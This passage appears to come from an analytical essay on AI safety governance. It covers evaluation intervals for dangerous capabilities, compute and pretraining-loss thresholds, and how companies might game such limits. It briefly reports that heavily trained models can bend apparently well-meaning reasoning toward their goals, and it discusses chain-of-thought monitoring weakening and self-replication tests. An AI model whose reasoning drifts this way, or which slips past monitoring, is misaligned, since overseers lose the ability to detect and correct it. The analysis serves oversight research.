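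A new insight could also produce a very large gain from a little more research effort. If intelligence depends on one simple algorithm that nobody has found yet, developers might discover it in a single step. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, but large discontinuities are rare. It says it would find the argument compelling if there were strong reasons to think intelligence is unusually simple and if very simple inventions caused discontinuities. Davidson's model can't settle this because, in it, capability improves continuously with software research effort. A plot against effective compute can't settle it either, because it hides such breakthroughs.

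The GPT-3 models' sudden improvement at arithmetic shows that a single skill can appear after a modest increase in compute. Whether this could happen to most work at once depends on how much different tasks have in common. If AI could do most parts of most jobs but lost track of long projects, fixing that one weakness would let it do much more work with little extra input. Davidson's companion post gives another reason to expect a small gap, which is that the tasks within a job are hard to separate. An AI that can take over 20% of them without much reorganization may already be close to doing the whole job. Researchers could check whether AI systems fail at unrelated kinds of work for the same reason, and whether one improvement fixes those failures together.

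## Which axis should safety rules and warning systems use?

Some AI companies have promised to test a model for dangerous abilities again whenever an input has grown by a set amount. This works only if no dangerous ability goes from negligible to reliable between two tests, which depends on how steeply such abilities rise on the chosen axis.

### How far apart can the tests be?

In the S-curve used earlier, k sets the steepness and x₀ is the compute at which a model succeeds half the time. Suppose tests are run at x₀/2 and 2x₀, a fourfold increase in compute. With k = 1, success rises from 33% to 67%, so the ability is already partly developed at the first test. With k = 4, success rises from 6% to 94%, so the first result looks reassuring even though the ability is almost complete by the second test.

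| Steepness k | Success before and after a fourfold interval | Before and after a twofold interval | Widest interval that guarantees a test between 10% and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% and 67% | 41% and 59% | 9-fold |
| 2 | 20% and 80% | 33% and 67% | 3-fold |
| 4 | 6% and 94% | 20% and 80% | 1.7-fold |

Developers don't know where x₀ is, so they can't centre their tests on it, but they can ask how close together tests must be for at least one to fall between an alarm level and a dangerous level. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) set one threshold at 50% success on a set of tasks related to a model copying itself and surviving without human help. Suppose that is the dangerous level and the alarm level is 10%. Between the two, the odds of success rise ninefold, from 1:9 to 1:1. On this curve the odds grow as compute to the power k, so tests can be at most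 a factor of 9^(1/k) apart in compute. Testing at every fourfold increase in compute guarantees a warning only if k is below about 1.6, and testing at every doubling only if k is below about 3.2.

Nobody knows k for an ability that no model has shown yet. To estimate it, a developer needs at least two scores clearly above zero, and if k is 4 and models are spaced at fourfold intervals, the first such score could be above 90%. Setting the alarm at a lower score helps only to a limited extent. An alarm at 1% would go off at 1/99 of x₀ if k is 1, but at about a third of x₀ if k is 4. On a test of 100 tasks, 1% is also just one success, which could be luck. Snell and colleagues' method of training weaker models on examples of the task is more promising, since it sometimes gave warning about one fourfold interval ahead.

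### Company intervals and what replaced them

Anthropic's 2023 policy called for evaluations at every fourfold increase in effective compute. In December 2023, OpenAI promised to evaluate its models "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. If effective compute grows 30-fold a year, the rate implied by the estimates in the section on algorithms, a fourfold increase takes about five months and a twofold increase about two and a half.

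Both intervals depend on how much more efficient methods have become, which is uncertain. Suppose a company doubles its compute, believes its methods have become twice as efficient, and therefore schedules a test. If the methods have actually become six times as efficient, its effective compute has grown 12-fold since the last test, not 4-fold.

Anthropic also tried to allow for later stages of training by counting a model as dangerous if further training at less than 1% of the original cost would give it a dangerous ability. That margin was sensible in 2023, but reasoning models have since gained a great deal from much larger amounts of reinforcement learning.

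The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July 2026 relies on regular Risk Reports and on arguments that a model is safe. Anthropic writes that it can't yet say in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. This lets the company use new evidence, but outsiders can more easily check whether a company ran a test on schedule than whether its argument is good.

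One of the new thresholds, for automated AI research, measures progress against the date. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic will also consider it met if AI progress runs at twice the expected pace and twice the fastest pace sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI, as long as automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

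The second case has all the difficulties described in the section on recent acceleration. METR's plausible range for the speed-up at Anthropic includes values above and below the threshold, and companies would learn of a lasting change of pace only after several models. Anthropic partly allows for this by counting expected doublings as well as observed ones.

OpenAI's *Updating our preparedness framework* describes a similar move towards judging models by what they can do. OpenAI now relies on automated tests that it can run often, which it calls "scalable evaluations", and on Capabilities Reports, which assess whether a model has crossed a risk threshold.

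### Legal thresholds on training compute

The main laws use a single threshold of training compute rather than a repeated interval. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise. Since August 2025, the developer has had to test such a model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and counts compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A 2023 US executive order also used 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

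The best argument for compute is that before a training run starts, the developer knows roughly how much it will use, so regulators can impose duties before a dangerous model exists. Test scores are available only after training. Compute is also a physical quantity that inspectors can check against chips and electricity use, and it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of benchmark.

But a fixed threshold covers less and less of what it was meant to cover. If methods improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a developer can match last year's 10²⁶-FLOP model with about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To keep the threshold at the same level of ability, lawmakers would have to divide it by about six every year. That would also bring in many ordinary models, since compute alone doesn't show whether a training run was well designed or wasteful.

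Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observed that lawmakers largely assumed larger pretraining runs were the path to stronger AI. He pointed to growing evidence that progress from pretraining might be stalling and that companies were turning to reasoning instead. Reasoning did become a major source of progress, but the stall in pretraining didn't last, judging by the break that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's pretraining loss. Rules based on only one of the two would have missed progress from the other.

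Kaplan's disclosure about training compute is the strongest evidence against the current thresholds, because it puts most of the Claude models released in 2026 below California's threshold, many of them well below. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably still covers most of them. California's law still applies to Anthropic if even one of its models is above the threshold, as Mythos and Fable may be, but the duty to publish a report before releasing a model applies only to models above the threshold.

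The disclosure matters even more for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN cites Plan A, a proposal whose supporters reasoned that companies could safely publish better algorithms because inspectors would watch every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need less compute than the planners assumed, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concludes that secret projects would be easier to run, so a pause could not last as long.

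Vladimir Nesov replies that the implications depend on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods need a third of the compute, matching it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP. His figures are guesses, but he makes a fair point that most of a company's models can fall below a compute threshold that still covers the ones regulators care about most, at least until methods improve again.

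Regulators could also limit how much of a company's compute goes into improving AI, instead of limiting single training runs. Dean and Larsen illustrate this with a company that cuts the share of its compute used for capabilities research from 66% to 20%. They argue that strict auditing could keep the error in such figures to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat, but that basic logging would not be enough.

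Under the formula Tadepalli used for Anthropic, a cut of that size would slow software progress by about 42% if research labour stayed the same. Restoring the old pace would take 2.7 times as much research labour, so the limit could lose much of its effect just as AI began to speed up research.

### Limits on pretraining loss

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that companies adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. No company would cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage at length. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. He expects current methods of auditing alignment to work less well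 at losses of 0.68 to 0.70, where he projects new abilities.

Loss has an advantage over compute because it falls whether a company adds chips, finds better methods or improves its data. thezvi quotes a METR employee who prefers it to compute alone for this reason. Loss also reflects research progress whether people or AI systems did the research. Developers can measure loss throughout a training run, so they can stop at an agreed value instead of discovering afterwards that they passed it.

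Loss may also track the abilities that are hardest to monitor. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that chain-of-thought monitoring is becoming less reliable, partly because better pretraining makes models much smarter even without written reasoning. In a later essay, he writes that reasoning at length doesn't lower a model's loss, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A limit on loss would therefore restrain what models can do without written reasoning, while leaving more room for abilities that rely on reasoning a monitor can read.

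It is hard to say how much notice such a limit gives. OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months at the pace of 2026, but would take almost three years at the pace of 2022 to 2025. The compute needed is also uncertain, because it depends on the unknown floor. Suppose loss above the floor falls by 11% for every tenfold increase in compute, as in the first section's example. Going from 0.70 to 0.68 then takes about 2.8 times the compute if the floor is at 0.3, and about 87 times if it is at 0.6. The same window could therefore fit within a single fourfold interval of compute or span more than three.

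Comparing companies is an easier problem. Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token, so Davidmanheim warns that Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit than they are. Dividing the total loss by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens removes this distortion. Companies would also have to use the same text, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could supply it fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

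Cheating is harder to rule out. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite loss, because it gives zero probability to any text containing a Z. Auditors would notice that trick, but a company could also train on a different objective or choose data that worsens the loss without doing much harm to useful abilities. It may be unclear whether such a change is cheating. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

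### When one input is limited, effort moves to another

Kaplan sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Companies would have reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. According to the summary of the post in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. They could also game the measure, though regulatory scrutiny might deter them.

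Kaplan warns that more reinforcement learning "may be a more dangerous path", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki's own September essay supports this worry. He writes that a model trained hard enough on very difficult objectives can learn to bend its apparently well-meaning reasoning to reach the goal. A limit that moved effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning could therefore slow progress but make the resulting models less trustworthy.

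GPT-4o and o3 have almost equal losses and very different abilities, so such a shift is clearly possible. Ivanov estimated its size in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. For 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, he measured the loss of the underlying pretrained model in a way that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. He then fitted a line to predict a model's ECI score from this loss and its release date. At constant loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best such models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%).

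If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on loss would roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov doesn't know whether it would. The models in his sample came from developers who were free to improve pretraining. Under a cap, they would put more money and people into the later stages, so progress might slow by less than half. It could also slow by more than half, because some open models learn from the outputs of stronger closed ones, and that source of progress would weaken if a cap slowed the closed models too. Better reinforcement learning may also need better pretraining.

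Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough that later training could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. A cap on loss might then fail to prevent the feedback loop that Kaplan most wants to keep under human oversight. They still favour a cap, because slower progress is useful even if it isn't enough, and because companies could add limits on later training to an existing standard.

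Their larger concern is overhang, because researchers under a cap could keep finding better pretraining methods without using them. Suppose a cap lasts a year, during which available compute grows fivefold and methods become six times as efficient. The first unrestricted run could then use 30 times the old effective compute. A step of that size, centred on x₀, takes an ability with k = 1 from 15% to 85% and one with k = 2 from 3% to 97%, so the cap would have turned a steady rise into something close to a jump.

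Larsen and colleagues note that almost every way of slowing AI has a version of this problem. If companies move compute out of research, they can move it back. If they delay releases, stronger models pile up unreleased. An overhang is harmful on balance only if the later burst of progress does more damage than the extra time did good. Regulators can also soften the burst by lifting a limit gradually. They could split a 30-fold increase into four equal steps of about 2.3-fold, with time for tests after each. This works only if no company takes all four steps at once and nobody steals or leaks the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues would therefore prefer a cap that also limited research on better pretraining.

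Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or is likely to find out soon. Changing the axis doesn't solve this problem. If the milestone for better monitoring is too vague or too easy, companies will pass the limit without being any safer, even if they measure the loss well.

### Using several measures

Each measure misses gains from a different source:

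| Axis | When a developer knows its position | What the axis can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before the run | Better methods and data |
| Effective compute | Roughly before, more accurately after | Errors in the multiplier |
| Pretraining loss | During the run | Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning |
| Share of compute used for research | Continuously, with good records | AI labour that makes each experiment more useful |
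| Test scores | After training | Abilities that nobody tests for |
| Pace of progress | After several models | Early signs of an acceleration |

Kaplan proposes instead to use several measures together, including loss, and to have both company evaluators and independent testers check them. Besides its figures on AI-led research and compute allocation, Anthropic has begun to publish a measure of how well it oversees its AI agents. The figures on AI-led research could reveal a feedback loop before a doubling in the pace of progress confirmed it. None of these measures directly shows what a model can do, so they can't replace tests for dangerous abilities.

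Pachocki also mentions "other measurements" in his proposal, so the two proposals are closer than the debate over loss suggests. They differ more on who should check. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki named no adjudicator in his November post, although he had suggested auditors, government agencies or international bodies in his September essay. Davidmanheim would go further than either and stop all training until rules are agreed.

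One way to combine the axes is to repeat the tests whenever any one of several triggers is reached, for example when training compute has doubled, loss has fallen by an agreed amount, or three months have passed. A company that improved its models through reinforcement learning alone might not reach the compute or loss trigger, but it would still have to test every three months. If effective compute grows 30-fold a year, it grows 2.3-fold in three months. By the earlier calculation, testing that often guarantees a warning for abilities with k up to about 2.6.

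If the pace of progress doubled, as Anthropic's policy defines it, effective compute would grow 900-fold a year, or 5.5-fold in three months. Testing every three months would then guarantee a warning only for k up to about 1.3. To keep the original protection, the company would have to test every six or seven weeks, which would halve the time its staff had to run each round of tests and act on the results.
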